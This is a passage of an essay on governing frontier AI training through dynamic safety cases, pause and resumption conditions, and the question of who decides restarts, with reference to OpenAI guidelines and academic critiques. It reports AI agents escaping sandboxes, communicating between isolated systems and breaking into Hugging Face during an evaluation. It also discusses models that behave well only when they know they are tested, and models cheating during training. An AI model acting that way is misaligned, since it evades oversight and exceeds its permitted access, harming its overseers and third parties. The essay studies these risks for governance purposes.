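A safety case also goes out of date. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which engineers would keep revising as a system operated. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They attach measurable indicators to the claims in a case, so that a bad reading flags the affected part of the argument for review. The indicators work like Dewar's signposts, with much of the monitoring automated. Like the signposts, they can only warn about something that somebody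 decided to measure.

### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, during its second long pause of the year and three days before it restarted training. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an aspiration because, it said, AI models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability, which makes it difficult to argue about them as rigorously as engineers do about aircraft or nuclear plants. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into settled practice.

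Several of the guidelines are what Dewar calls shaping actions. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends cleaning training data, making sure that training never rewards a model for cheating, and letting versions of the model from the training run attack the sandboxes so that staff can find and close the gaps.

Other guidelines set conditions for stopping. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model behaves well only when it knows it is being checked. A high-priority alert should call a member of staff and automatically pause the affected run, so that nobody has to argue for stopping it first. OpenAI also recommends keeping records of the model's actions that nobody can alter, which would help investigators work out which premise had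 failed.

The guidelines cover only RL training. OpenAI's rules for later stages are elsewhere, and the risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to released models and some internal uses. A fault that staff discover during training could undermine the case for a release, but only if someone reports it to the people doing those risk assessments. The safety reviews that OpenAI now holds between stages are an obvious place to do this.

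### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. They were discussing earlier proposals, chiefly those of Clymer and colleagues and of Buhl and colleagues in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). In other industries, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and lasts until the system is scrapped. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and tests confirm that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers instead tend to build a model, test it and then write down why it seems safe to release.

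They also warn against "paper safety", documents that managers produce to approve a decision they have already made. A company can write a thorough case the week before a launch it has no intention of cancelling. They point out faults in the arguments too, such as a diagram with evidence directly beneath a claim and no explanation of why the evidence supports it. The arrhythmia drugs show how much that explanation matters.

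Much of this criticism is persuasive, but the comparison with engines has limits. Engineers can often explain why an engine part will hold, but nobody can yet explain a large model's behaviour in the same detail, so the argument has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods used elsewhere may not work for AI. Buhl and colleagues also included training in their account of what developers should be able to justify, though Feakins and colleagues think the discussion of it was too brief.

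Clymer and colleagues suggest turning some safety arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases should stay flexible, which counts against fixing conditions in advance. But a manager under pressure to launch can exploit a flexible argument. The company could fix in advance the signs that would require it to stop and leave the safety argument open to revision, provided nobody revises it to avoid stopping.

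Clymer and colleagues also suggest reading each safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but a developer would still benefit from assigning someone to look for failed premises, whatever the resulting document is called.

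### What must be shown before work restarts

A developer that pauses work needs a resumption condition, which states what it must show before the work may restart. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. "More evidence" is too vague to be a condition, since any favourable result would satisfy it.

Critics call OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level circular, because the company writes the standard for ending the halt. The board's safety committee can check that managers followed the procedure, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were good enough.

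A condition also needs to state which activities it covers, because evidence that safeguards work in one activity does not justify another activity that runs without them. OpenAI restored staff access to its long-running model after testing a new monitoring system. But it had switched off its deployment safeguards for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack.

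*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme for several developers. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers study the danger, add precautions, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. Public pressure, a contract between the developers, a shared auditor or the law could hold them to the scheme. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that competition law might be an obstacle. The scheme would reduce developers' fear of pausing alone, but Alaga and Schuett leave open which precautions would be adequate for each danger.

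They set the bar for resuming higher than the one for pausing because a system that hasn't improved can pass a new test by luck. Suppose a company pauses because its monitor misses 10 per cent of forbidden actions, then tests the same monitor on 100 new forbidden actions. The monitor would pass 58 per cent of the time if the company allows up to ten misses, but only 6 per cent of the time if it allows up to five.

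Repeated testing weakens even the stricter bar. If the company retests the unimproved monitor on a new set of 100 actions each time, the monitor has about a one in four chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The monitoring board faces the same problem when it looks at its data repeatedly, except that here the false signal is reassuring. The company can avoid this by pooling the results of every attempt, and the unimproved monitor would then almost never pass.

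Developers can reply that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for models this capable. Even a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leaders, leaves much of this open. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until monitoring reaches a "concrete milestone", with an industry standard to define the milestones, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But he accepts that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and miss some improvements in reasoning, InfoCom reports.

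The September pause gives the reply some support. According to The Tribune, OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes and found ways to communicate between systems that were supposed to be isolated. The Straits Times reports that they also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Nobody writing resumption conditions in August could have known to include a repair to Brotli.

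OpenAI could have written in August that agents would attack the new environments for a stated period, that any escape would restart that period, and that people who had not built the defences would judge the result. A developer can specify a test without knowing which faults it will find. The developer can publish the condition as provisional and tighten it later, as long as it explains any change before resuming the paused work.

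Another approach comes from British safety law, which requires those responsible for a danger to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This standard doesn't need an exact number, but someone other than the company that would pay for the improvements must judge whether it has been met.

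A pause of fixed length is easier to check, but it ends whether or not the developer has learned anything. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said that the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. After a safety failure, a fixed date is useful mainly as a deadline for reviewing the evidence and deciding whether to restart, keep waiting or abandon the plan.

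### Who should decide

The people best placed to notice a problem are rarely the most independent. The ratings below are rough and depend on each body's access and authority.

| Who decides | Independence | Knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | Low, because its own work would stop | Very detailed | Minutes |
| Internal safety group | Moderate, because it has the same employer | Detailed | Hours or days |
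| Board | Moderate to high, depending on its members | Mostly what managers tell it | Days or weeks |
| Outside reviewer | High, unless it depends on the company for future work | Depends on access | Weeks or months |
| Regulator | High, apart from political pressure | Limited unless developers must report | Often months |

Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four new outside assessors, is sending six people to work inside the company for four months and will publish two reports, according to thezvi. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms give the team far more knowledge than an ordinary outsider has, but a four-month assessment is too slow to stop a training run that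 has just gone wrong.

Regulators in other industries can have a stronger role. Since 1992, operators of British offshore oil and gas installations have had to submit safety cases to a regulator, which decides whether to accept them. An AI regulator with that power would need technical staff who could recognise a weak argument. According to the Turkish news site Anews, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on superintelligence and say developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. InfoCom reports that they do not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

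A developer can separate the power to stop a run from the power to restart it. It can let the project team, the safety group or an automatic alert stop a run, since a mistaken stop usually delays work by only hours or days. It can require someone more independent to approve the restart, because that is when there is time to look at the evidence and when the team most wants to carry on. Experiments on escalation of commitment modestly support having different people make the initial decision and the one that follows.

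But staff may hesitate to stop anything if every restart takes three weeks. OpenAI's 30-minute rule suggests a way round this. If the team can show that an alert was false, it can resume at once, and only a real or unexplained failure goes to the reviewer.

The balance is different for a commitment to hold back. If the premise in doubt is that rivals are taking similar care, the project team has no special knowledge, because it can't see inside other laboratories. A regulator that receives reports from every developer, or an assessor that works in several of them, may know more than anyone at the company that is waiting. The developer also doesn't have to decide within half an hour whether to end the pause, so it loses little by letting the regulator or assessor examine the evidence first.
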